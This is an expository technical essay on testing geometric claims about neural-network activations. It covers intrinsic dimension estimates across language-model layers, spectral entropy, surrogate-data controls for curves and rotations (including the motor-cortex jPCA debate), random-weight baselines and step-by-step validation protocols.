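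The theorem is correct in the limit of vanishingly small distances, but the effect of log L shrinks very slowly as r decreases. Suppose L is 100 and μ(r) is exactly rᵈ. At r = 10⁻⁴, the inequality allows the ratio to rise from d to 2d. Even at r = 10⁻²⁰, it allows an increase of 11%.

### A thin strip

If 1,000 points are scattered at random over a flat strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 units wide, the average gap between points along the strip is ten times its width. The width therefore hardly affects the distances between neighbours, and TwoNN should give a dimension of about 1.1.

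Widening the strip a hundredfold makes it 0.01 units wide. A point's nearest neighbour is now typically 0.0016 away and can lie in any direction, so TwoNN should give about 1.9. The widening is a Lipschitz map with L = 100, and the strip has two dimensions both before and after it, so the theorem holds even though the estimate rises.

With 100,000 points, TwoNN would have given 1.9 even before the stretching. A map that moves no two points farther apart can also raise the estimate, because shrinking the strip's length a hundredfold produces the same shape as the stretching did, at a smaller size.

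Valeriani and colleagues note that variation in pixel brightness can alter the estimates considerably. If brightness dominates the distances between raw images and the first layers of a network reduce that variation, the estimate will rise even though the network has only removed variation. This may partly explain the rise in the first layers of image networks.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest, as a minimal test for future estimators, that estimates should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. The strip shows why a method that works from a finite sample can't be expected to pass. It would have to return a dimension of 2 for the unstretched strip, whose points lie almost exactly on a line.

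Under the strict definition, a language model's activations have dimension zero at every layer, so a profile that rises or falls across layers is wrong. Schulte and Rügamer make an exception for images, because light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it. But ignoring the graininess of pixels already means choosing a scale below which details don't count.

Some of the criticism does apply to Cheng and colleagues. They explain that dimension depends on scale, but also say the true value probably lies where the estimate levels off. A plateau can show that an estimate is stable, but it doesn't make it the quantity in the theorem.

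### Vectors that depend on other tokens

A second gap between the theorem and the language model results is that the theorem requires each layer's vector to be a function of the previous layer's vector. This holds for all the token vectors in a text taken together, but not for the last token's vector alone, because attention also brings in information from other positions.

If thousands of texts all end with the word "bank" and a model adds no position vectors to its embeddings, the last token starts from the same vector in every text. These starting vectors form a single point, which has dimension zero. After one layer, the last token's vector differs between texts about rivers and texts about loans. No function of the starting vector alone could have produced this difference, because that vector was identical across the texts.

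The theorem does limit the dimension of all the token vectors taken together. Selecting the last token's vector from the whole set is itself a Lipschitz map, so the last token's dimension can never exceed that of the complete input. Suppose, ignoring the discreteness of text, that each of 19 earlier tokens varied along one continuous direction and the last token was fixed. The last token's true dimension could then rise from 0 to 19 without violating the theorem.

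The same gap affects the averages over positions that Valeriani and colleagues used, because two texts with the same average at one layer can have different averages at the next. It also affects Schulte and Rügamer's own tests on vision transformers, which follow a summary token. That token starts out identical for every image, so its true dimension has to rise for it to carry any information about the image. The theorem best fits convolutional networks, where researchers use all the activations in a layer.

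### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the profiles. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, recorded the last token's activations at every layer, and again found estimates that rose in the early layers. The width of the residual stream can't explain the rise, because it is 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine similarity between passages, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, also hardly changed. It stayed at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

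The vectors grew longer with depth, and the distances between neighbours grew too. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that this expansion drives the estimates, but expansion alone can't, because the estimates depend on the ratio of the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours. If those neighbours are 10 and 11 units away, the ratio is 1.1, which is typical of about 7 dimensions. Doubling every distance gives 20 and 22, and the ratio is still 1.1.

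The ratio of the far neighbour's distance to the near neighbour's falls only if the near distance grows by a larger factor. Schulte and Rügamer found that the two distances grew by similar amounts in the early layers. Adding 10 to distances of 10 and 11, for example, lowers their ratio from 1.1 to 1.05, which is typical of about 14 dimensions. Growing distances alone therefore don't explain the rise in estimated dimension, which depends on how the distances change relative to one another.

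Their results for convolutional networks support this, since the estimates rose in the early layers even though the vectors tended to get shorter with depth. The average cosine similarity is also inconclusive. Nearly all the pairs in the average are far apart, so close neighbours could become much less similar without noticeably changing it.

The estimate could rise because a layer adds to each passage's vector a component specific to that passage, at right angles to the existing differences between passages. This would add about the same amount to every squared distance, as random noise does, and so raise the estimate.

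A rise in the estimate doesn't show that the model is forming abstractions, because the estimate would rise whether the layer had added a useful analysis of the context or something the model never uses. The classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained are better evidence of abstraction.

### The match with spectral entropy

Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads over linear directions. They measured the spread with an entropy. If pₖ is component k's share of the total variance, the entropy is

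S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum is zero when all the variance lies in one direction and log D when D directions share it equally. Like the participation ratio, it summarises the eigenvalues in one number, but it gives more weight to small eigenvalues than the participation ratio does. Across the layers of language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers, the entropy rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did.

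The resemblance between the TwoNN estimate and the entropy is a finding about trained networks, not something the mathematics guarantees. When the thin strip becomes a hundred times wider, the TwoNN estimate rises from 1.1 to 1.9. The entropy, which has a maximum of 0.69 for two directions, rises only from almost 0 to 0.001, because the width still accounts for just one ten-thousandth of the variance.

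Two smooth curves that both rise in early layers and fall in late ones will look alike whatever their causes, so it is hard to judge how strong a finding their similarity is. A more demanding comparison would check whether the two measures also change together when something other than the layer changes, such as the text or the stage of training.

Unlike the neighbour estimates, entropy can be interpreted without assuming a smooth surface or a limit at zero distance. But it cannot fully replace them, because it describes the whole cloud of activations, and some of the most interesting results depend on small neighbourhoods.

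### Vocabulary changes the estimates

Baroni and Macocco, who co-wrote the abstraction-phase paper, returned to the subject with Osman in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026). The paper cites Schulte and Rügamer's critique but does not dispute the theorem. It examines how the estimates depend on the number of different words at the ends of the passages.

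One study began by comparing nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. In ordinary text, the estimated dimension was much higher for nouns in nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so this difference is weak evidence that nouns have richer meanings. When the study used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

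To see why, they built eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, varying the number of different final nouns in a set from 1 to 10,000. In the early and middle layers, passages that end in the same word form a tight cluster. In the set with 100 nouns and 100 passages for each, a passage's 8th and 16th neighbours usually end in the same noun as the passage, so when Gride compares those two, the estimate describes how context changes one word. The 256th and 512th neighbours must both end in other nouns, so an estimate from them describes how the nouns are arranged.

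The switch begins when the farther neighbour's rank reaches the number of passages per word, and it is complete when the nearer neighbour's rank also reaches that number. Osman and colleagues confirmed this at six scales and in eight models, without fitting any parameters. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave the same result.

As long as the neighbours share the same word, sets with fewer nouns have higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that a larger cluster lets the estimator sample more of a word's variation. Cluster edges may be a simpler explanation. If a word has only slightly more passages than the estimator uses, the neighbourhood reaches the edge of the cluster, which lowers the estimate.

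At scales close to the switch, a sharp second peak appeared in the late layers. Osman and colleagues consider this peak an artifact. The clusters loosen towards the output, until in the most varied sets only 20% to 40% of a passage's closest neighbours share its last word. At a scale near the switch, the estimator therefore moves from one kind of neighbour to the other partway through the network.

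This could also contribute to the late second peaks that Cheng and colleagues saw in ordinary text. In a sample of 10,000 passages, a common word such as "the" can end hundreds, while a rare word ends only one. An estimate at any single scale therefore mixes neighbourhoods around common words with neighbourhoods around rare ones, and the mixture changes as the clusters loosen.

The peak in the middle layers was much more robust. It appeared at all six scales, both within the clusters of single words and between them. The scales span a much narrower range of distances than of neighbour ranks, because in 20 dimensions the 512th neighbour is only about 19% farther away than the 16th. But the peak remained even when the neighbours changed substantially, from ones with the same last word to ones with different last words.

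The sample's vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the middle peak. The pattern at these six scales is stable enough to need an explanation, whether or not one calls it dimension. Because all six scales are finite, however, the result doesn't counter Schulte and Rügamer's theorem.

### What local dimension predicts

An estimate can measure dimension poorly and still help predict something else. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared many vision models using pictures that people had viewed in a brain scanner. For each model, they computed the Levina–Bickel estimate with 100 neighbours and measured how well the model's activations predicted the brain responses and how well they matched the activations of the most accurate model.

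Models with lower estimates did better on all of these measures and were more accurate on ImageNet. The correlations were strongest for small neighbourhoods and weakened as the neighbourhoods grew. To check whether sample size was responsible, Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis within the 1,000 nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen picture and compared this with random samples of the same size. The correlations held up among the nearest neighbours.

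These results are evidence that the estimates are meaningful, and they suggest that a measure of the whole cloud, such as entropy, would miss something. They don't depend on the theorem, since a statistic can predict accuracy without converging to any true dimension. But the relationship doesn't always run in the same direction. In the language models that Cheng and colleagues studied, there was a weak trend for better models to have higher peaks.

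Model size is an obvious alternative explanation. Yu and colleagues found that larger models and models trained on more data had lower local dimension. Such models also tend to be more accurate, so all the measures could improve without low dimension causing the improvement. Comparing models with the same size and training data would show how much the dimension estimate adds to what those two factors already predict.

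## Tests that separate artifacts from real structure

A curve or a dimension peak is evidence of structure only if data without that structure would rarely produce it. To find out how rarely, researchers generate surrogate data, which keep chosen properties of the real data and are random otherwise. They run the same analysis on, say, 999 surrogate data sets and count how many give a result at least as extreme as the real one. If b of them do, the p-value is

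(1 + b) / 1,000

A small p-value means that the process behind the surrogates is unlikely to have produced the real data. Any property of the real data that the surrogates lack could be the reason, so the choice of which properties to preserve matters far more than the number of surrogates.

### A shuffle that makes noise look significant

An easy way to make surrogates is to shuffle the values of each coordinate separately over time. A reader of an online write-up about the random-walk artifact proposed this kind of test to guard against the artifact.

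The shuffle test gives the wrong answer for a pure random walk. In a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, PC1 explains 61% of the variance. Shuffling removes the similarity between neighbouring time points, and PC1 then explains only about 0.2%. PC1 explains more variance in the walk than in any of the 999 shuffled surrogates, so p = 0.001. The p-value is calculated correctly, but it only shows that neighbouring points resemble each other, which is true of any running sum.

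Shuffling whole time points, which keeps each activation vector intact, has a different flaw. The covariance matrix doesn't depend on the order of the rows, so every surrogate has exactly the same components and variance shares as the real data. Only the plots of the projections against time change, and they go from smooth to jagged for any smooth series, whether or not it has the structure in question.

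### Tests for curves

Better tests keep the running sum and randomise something more specific:

| Test | Keeps | Destroys | What a difference from the real data can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks with matched steps | Number of steps, their lengths and covariance | Drift and any relation between steps | Steady movement, or steps that depend on one another |
| Steps in random order | Every step, and the start and end points | The sequence of steps | Phases, or just a gradual change in step length |
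| Step directions in random order, lengths in place | Step lengths at each time, and the set of directions | When each direction occurs | Phases that step length can't explain |
| Random phases for each coordinate's steps | How each coordinate's steps correlate over time | Relations between coordinates | Signals that the coordinates share |
| Components of one run applied to another | The whole second run | The fit of the components to that run | Directions common to both runs |

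Matched random walks use the covariance of the real steps, which is hard to estimate from one trajectory. A path through 32 layers has only 32 steps, so surrogate steps drawn from their covariance lie in at most 32 dimensions. If the real steps are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between two surrogate steps is typically about 0.18, compared with about 0.016 for random steps in 4,096 dimensions. The surrogate curves are then noisier than those of a high-dimensional walk, so a clean arch can seem significant only because it is less noisy than the surrogates. Estimating the covariance from many prompts or training runs reduces this problem.

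A simpler version multiplies each real step by +1 or −1 at random and adds the steps up again. This removes drift but keeps each step's length and axis. If the steps are perpendicular, changing their signs does not change the curves, as it should not for a trajectory whose arch comes only from summing.

**Reordered steps.** Suppose a training run moves steadily in one direction for 50 steps and then in a perpendicular direction for 50 more. PC1 explains 80% of the variance and PC2 20%, the same four-to-one ratio as in a random walk. Reordering the steps mixes the two directions, so the path runs almost straight from start to end and PC2's share falls to about 1%. The test therefore detects the two phases, which the variance ratio alone would not have revealed.

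But reordering also detects gradual changes in step length. If steps get longer from layer to layer, PC2 reaches its turning point late. Reordering the steps moves the turning point back towards the middle, so the original one looks significant even if the step directions are unrelated. Reordering only the directions, while keeping each length in its place, avoids this mistake.

**Phase randomisation.** A Fourier transform writes each coordinate as a sum of waves. Phase randomisation keeps the size of every wave, shifts each one by a random amount and adds them up again. The new series is as smooth as the old one because it has the same power spectrum.

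Even this test can give a false positive on a random walk. The Fourier transform treats the series as periodic, so the surrogates behave like walks that return to their start. Their first two components each explain 30% of the variance, so the 61% explained by the real walk's first component again looks significant. Randomising the phases of the steps and then summing the steps solves the problem, because the steps have no trend and randomising their phases doesn't change their total.

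If every coordinate gets the same shifts, the covariance matrix doesn't change, so the surrogates have the same variance shares as the real data. Independent shifts change the matrix and are the right choice for testing whether the coordinates share more than smoothness.

**Components from another run.** Let v be the first component of one random walk, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the steps of a second, independent walk in the same space. The second walk's projection onto v at time t is

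s₁·v + s₂·v + … + sₜ·v

Since v comes from the first walk alone, each term is an independent random number of typical size 1/√d. The projection is therefore a one-dimensional random walk, not a cosine. With 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the first walk spans about 28 step lengths along v, while the second typically ends 0.3 step lengths from where it began. The component v explains 61% of the first walk's variance but about 0.01% of the second's.

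Shinn's warning about cross-validation doesn't apply here because it concerns splitting the neurons while keeping the same time points. This test applies the components from one run to another run with the same coordinates, so smoothness alone can't reproduce the curve in the second run.

A curve that carries over from one run to another shows that the runs share directions, but not that the curve has stages. Prompts share part of each layer's output, so projecting 500 new prompts onto components fitted to an earlier 500 will produce the same arch.

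In all these tests, researchers have to repeat on the surrogates every choice they made with the real data. If they picked the clearest circle among ten pairs of components, they have to do the same for each surrogate. The neuroscientist Humphries shows that seemingly harmless decisions about dimension reduction can make the data seem to support either the view that the method is only a convenient description or the opposing view that it reveals how the brain works.

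### Rotations in motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued for more than a decade over whether rotations in the activity of the motor cortex are real. In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates during a reach, which was surprising because a reach isn't rhythmic. They took it as evidence that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which current activity drives later activity, rather than a set of neurons that each encode something about the movement, such as its speed.

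They analysed nine data sets from four monkeys, with 27 to 108 types of reach in each, and averaged each neuron's firing rate over repetitions of the same reach. They then reduced the activity to six principal components and applied jPCA, a method they had designed to find rotations. It fits the equation

rate of change of x = Mx

where x is the vector of six components and M is a matrix with Mᵀ = −M. This restriction makes xᵀMx equal to its own negative, so it must be zero. The rate of change is then always at right angles to x, and the fitted system can turn x but can't lengthen or shorten it.

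The plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28% of the variance on average. In that plane, activity rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, even reaches in opposite directions. Neither simulated neurons that encoded the hand's velocity nor recordings from the arm muscles showed consistent rotation.

The curves alone are weak evidence. Churchland and colleagues plotted 200 milliseconds of activity. For two of the monkeys, they report fitted speeds of 8.8 to 13.5 radians per second, a turn of only about 100 to 155 degrees in that time. Smooth data can easily produce an arc of that size. The comparison with muscles is more useful, because muscle activity also rises and falls several times during a reach.

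Churchland and colleagues also used shuffles, which rearranged the neurons' responses between types of reach and destroyed the rotations. But almost any coordinated data will look different from a shuffled version if the shuffle destroys too much structure. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts that Michaels and colleagues later found rotations in simulated neurons that merely encoded movement, and that the original shuffles failed to distinguish these from dynamical rotations.

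**Surrogates with matched covariances.** In 2017 Elsayed and Cunningham introduced a stricter control. The recordings form an array with axes for neuron, time and type of reach, and the surrogate data match their means and covariances along each axis. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes this control and applies it to recordings from people with paralysis as they spoke.

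Many distributions have the required covariances, and the method picks the most random of them, the one with maximum entropy. This is a bell-shaped distribution. For any one reach, its covariance between neuron i at time s and neuron j at time t is a sum of terms of the form

w pᵢpⱼ qₛqₜ

where p is an eigenvector of the covariance between neurons, q is an eigenvector of the covariance between times, and w is a weight. Swapping i and j changes nothing. On average, then, neuron i leads neuron j exactly as much as j leads i.

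A rotation in a fixed direction requires one pattern of activity to lead another consistently. The surrogates are as smooth as the real data, so they contain the same phantom waves, but they rotate consistently only by chance. If jPCA fits the real data better than nearly all the surrogates, smoothness and correlated neurons cannot by themselves explain the rotation. According to the paper on travelling waves, Elsayed and Cunningham's test confirmed that the structure in motor cortex was not a by-product of simpler features.

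Besides smoothness, the order in which neurons fire could also explain the curved paths that jPCA finds. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed one of the original data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 types of reach. They sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked and found roughly the same order for every reach. When they split the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three average activities against each other, they got curved paths much like those from jPCA.

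They then simulated neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each neuron's activity followed a bell curve that peaked slightly later than the previous neuron's, with a random height for each reach. At first, jPCA returned only noise, because its default settings subtract each neuron's average over all reaches, which removes any sequence shared by every reach. When the simulated activity started 150 milliseconds later in half of the reaches, jPCA produced circles. When all the neurons peaked at the same time, it produced no circles, even if the starting time differed between reaches.

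The delay produces a rotation because subtracting the average leaves the difference between early and late versions of the same bell curve. This difference looks like the slope of the curve, with opposite signs for the two halves of the reaches, and it still appears in one neuron after another in order. A fixed sequence with some variation in timing is therefore enough for jPCA to find a rotation.

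Early neurons always lead late ones in such a sequence, so it should also pass Elsayed and Cunningham's test, and the two results are compatible. The surrogate test makes smoothness an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish a dynamical system from any other cause of a consistent firing order. Lebedev and colleagues point out that jPCA would find rotations even in neurons pooled from different monkeys, although those neurons don't drive one another.

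Another of their demonstrations is less convincing. They used regression to turn the recorded activity into a circle and a figure eight, and both shapes also appeared for reaches left out of the fit. This shows how easily weighted sums of many neurons' activity can be fitted to a chosen curve when every reach follows a similar time course. But the regression could weight each of the 218 neurons separately to match a given target, whereas jPCA had to find its plane within six components.

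**Later replies.** The travelling-wave paper (2024), which Lebedev co-wrote, extended the argument to 59 recordings from five sources. It proves that a travelling wave is sufficient for rotation within a single type of reach, but says that it isn't necessary. It also reports that a wave model fits all the data sets well, but this is weak evidence because the wave appears after sorting neurons by when they peak. Sorting independent smooth noise the same way also puts the peaks along a diagonal. A fairer test would sort the neurons using half the trials and look for the wave in the other half.

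Some evidence supports the original claim, or at least makes it hard to dismiss the rotations as a product of the method. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* used jPCA with the same number of components for both movements and found rotations during reaching, but weak ones or none during grasping. If jPCA produced strong rotations from any smooth recording, it should have produced them for grasping too. The analysis used the 700-millisecond window that gave the strongest rotations, so their strength should be compared with that of rotations found by the same search in surrogate data.

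*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* tests whether activity reflects outside signals or internal dynamics, without looking for rotation. If neurons respond to a few outside signals, each neuron's activity is a mixture of those signals, and the data are simplest when compared across neurons. If activity follows linear dynamics, the starting state determines all later activity, and the data are simplest when compared across conditions, such as types of reach. Recordings from visual cortex were simplest across neurons, and those from motor cortex were simplest across conditions. Only dynamical models reproduced the pattern in motor cortex.

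This is better evidence for dynamics than the rotations are, but it is inconclusive for a similar reason. A fixed sequence of firing that is stronger for some reaches than for others needs one component across reaches and many across neurons, regardless of what produces the sequence.

*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* suggests that the rotations could also come from the brain continuously correcting the movement in response to signals from the arm. The researchers tested for rotations using 1,000 draws of Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates, but the test had too little statistical power when there were few signals. Rotations that were significant in the full set of neurons were no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals. A non-significant result from a few muscle signals would therefore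 have been little evidence about whether muscle activity rotates, so they compared the strength of the rotations in equally large sets of signals instead.

The rotations very probably reflect real structure in the activity of motor cortex. No projection of the recordings can show whether the cortex generates that structure by itself, receives it from elsewhere or produces it through feedback, because that is a question about causes.

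### Networks with random weights

Researchers who study artificial networks can replace the learned weights with random ones and repeat the analysis, a control that neuroscientists lack. If the pattern remains, training isn't needed to produce it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders, whose learned directions are called latents. To judge whether a latent is meaningful, they had a language model write an explanation of when it is active. They then tested whether a model given that explanation could distinguish texts in which the active tokens were marked correctly from texts in which they were marked incorrectly.

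Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model:

- all the weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training began.

They also included a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, even when the same word was repeated.

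In many settings, especially with larger models, the latents of random models scored about as well as those of trained models. Only the control with fresh vectors scored close to chance. A random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained models from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. This entropy is low if the latent responds to only one or a few tokens. It tended to stay low in random models but rose with depth in trained ones, which suggests that later latents in trained models respond to something more general than a particular word.

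The experiment shows that a high explanation score is weak evidence of learned computation, because simple latents score highly too, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are artifacts. Similarly, if a random network produces the same arch as a trained one, the arch isn't evidence of learning, though the trained network may still have learned something that doesn't appear in the plot.

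A pattern that disappears with random weights can still be an artifact. Training changes the size of each layer's output, how similar the outputs are and which words lie close together. The random layers that Sarfati and colleagues tested, for example, added too little to move a token far. Random weights with the same variance as the trained ones make the output sizes more similar but don't guarantee that they match. Researchers should therefore measure the step lengths in both networks before comparing their curves.

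### What interventions add

Interventions test whether a network uses a direction or a plane, but not whether the curve in it has a meaningful shape. The work on weekdays showed that moving a point around a circle can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't calculate by rotation. Conversely, every step of a hand-built transformer can be essential even if its path looks like a random walk under PCA.

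An intervention needs controls, because an activation unlike any that the network normally produces may disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to the curve. One control is to move the activation the same distance in a random direction, preferably one in which natural activations also vary. Another is to move it to points in the same plane but off the curve, which tests whether the curve's shape matters. If a point in the gap of an arch has the same effect as the nearest point on the arch, the network uses the plane, but the test gives no evidence that it uses the curve.

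### Tests for dimension estimates

The simplest check on a dimension estimate is to repeat it with fewer points. For the participation ratio, the formula 1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/D makes it possible to extrapolate to an infinite sample. If PR(P) is the estimate from P samples, then

1/D ≈ 2/PR(P) − 1/PR(P/2)

With a true value of 100, the formula predicts estimates of 90.9 from 1,000 samples and 83.3 from 500, and combining them recovers 100. The extrapolation becomes sensitive to small errors in the estimates when D is much larger than P. For a true value of 4,096, a 1% error in the estimate from 1,000 samples changes the extrapolated value by about 10%.

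Nearest-neighbour estimates have no such formula, and their subsampling curves can look flat even when the estimates are far too low. It is more informative to calibrate the estimator on generated data of known dimension, with as many points and coordinates as the activations and similar noise, and plot the estimated dimension against the true one. Adly's estimate of 18.7 dimensions for a circle came from such a calibration.

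Calibration shows which true dimensions could have produced an observed estimate. With 1,000 points, a TwoNN estimate of 70 could come from a bell-shaped cloud with 200 dimensions or from noisy data with far fewer than 70 dimensions. If the noise level is unknown, as in a language model, the calibration has to cover a range of noise levels, and the result may be a wide interval of possible dimensions.

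**Gaussian data with identical covariance.** A third test separates what a nearest-neighbour estimator measures from what the covariance matrix already contains. Let X hold n centred activations, one per row, and let Q be a random rotation of lists of n numbers that leaves constant lists unchanged. The surrogate data are X′ = QX. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

X′ᵀX′ = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX

The covariance is therefore exactly the same, as are the participation ratio and spectral entropy. Each new point is a random mixture of all the old ones, which makes the cloud close to Gaussian and removes curvature, clusters and near-duplicates.

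For points on a clean circle, TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1 for the real data and about 2 for the surrogates. The difference shows that the data contain something the covariance doesn't capture, but this need not be a curve. Tight clusters or near-duplicates would also lower the estimate for the real data.

Applying the same Q at every layer also keeps the covariances between layers. If the surrogates' profile rises and falls across the layers like the real data's, the spread of variance over linear directions is enough to explain it. This would test Schulte and Rügamer's proposal much better than noting that two smooth curves look alike.

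### A protocol for a curve across 32 layers

Suppose a researcher averages the paths of 1,000 prompts through a 32-layer language model and finds that the average path forms an arch. PC1 explains 61% of the variance and PC2 explains 15%, and the path reverses direction along PC2 at layer 20. The researcher suspects that the model stops analysing the text there and starts preparing its output.

1. Write down the claim and the measurement that will test it, here the layer at which PC2 turns, before running any surrogates. Keep the same centring and scaling throughout.

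2. Measure the length of each layer's step and the cosines between steps. If the steps are perpendicular and their lengths change gradually, PC2 turns roughly where half of the path's total length is complete. If each step is 3% longer than the last, that happens at layer m, where (1.03ᵐ − 1)/(1.03³² − 1) = ½, so m is 19.7. A turn at layer 20 is then exactly what one would expect without any switch.

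3. Reorder the directions of the steps 999 times, with the lengths in place. If the steps are perpendicular, every surrogate gives the same curve and p = 1. The arch then provides no evidence for the switch, and only evidence of another kind can support it.

4. If the steps aren't perpendicular, test for two phases directly. For each possible boundary, calculate how much more similar the steps are within each side than across the boundary, and take the largest difference. Do the same for each surrogate, including the search for the best boundary.

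5. Repeat the analysis with other kinds of text and with random weights, after checking that the random layers write steps of similar length. The arch should carry over to other text because the layers are the same, so this step checks only whether the choice of prompts produced the result.

6. Look for the switch without PCA. One possible intervention is to exchange neighbouring layers and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. If the work really changes after layer 20, exchanging layers 20 and 21 should do more damage than exchanging neighbours on either side. A smooth change in damage across all the layers would not support a boundary.

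### A protocol for a dimension peak

Suppose TwoNN, applied to a language model's activations on 10,000 passages, gives 13 dimensions in the early layers, 22 at layer 10 and 13 again at layer 24. The claim to test is that the model builds its richest description of the text around layer 10.

1. Take one passage from each document, remove near-duplicates and use the same number of passages for every final word. Otherwise, the peak could reflect which passages happened to be neighbours.

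2. At each layer, divide the typical distance to the nearest neighbour by the typical distance between two random passages. If this ratio changes sharply at layer 10, the estimates describe different scales.

3. Repeat the estimates with 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 passages, and at several neighbour ranks. A peak that appears at only one sample size or rank is probably an artifact of scale.

4. Calibrate with artificial data, including noise. Adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the estimate by one plus that amount divided by the squared neighbour distance. An addition of 69% is therefore enough to turn 13 into 22. The peak could come from many small variations in the activations that have nothing to do with meaning.

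5. Make covariance-matched surrogates with the same Q at every layer and compare the height of the highest peak, wherever it occurs, with the height in the real data. If the surrogates have a similar peak, describe it as a change in linear spread. If they don't, check for clusters and uneven density before concluding that the activations lie on a curved surface.

6. Repeat the analysis with random weights and with shuffled words. If the peak disappears in both cases, it depends on training and on how the words fit together, but it could still consist of variation that the model never uses.

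7. Test that last possibility by intervention. At layer 10, remove the directions whose removal lowers the estimate most, and measure the effect on next-token prediction. Then remove the same amount of variance in randomly chosen directions. If the two have similar effects, the extra dimensions are no more important to the model's predictions than the rest of the variation.
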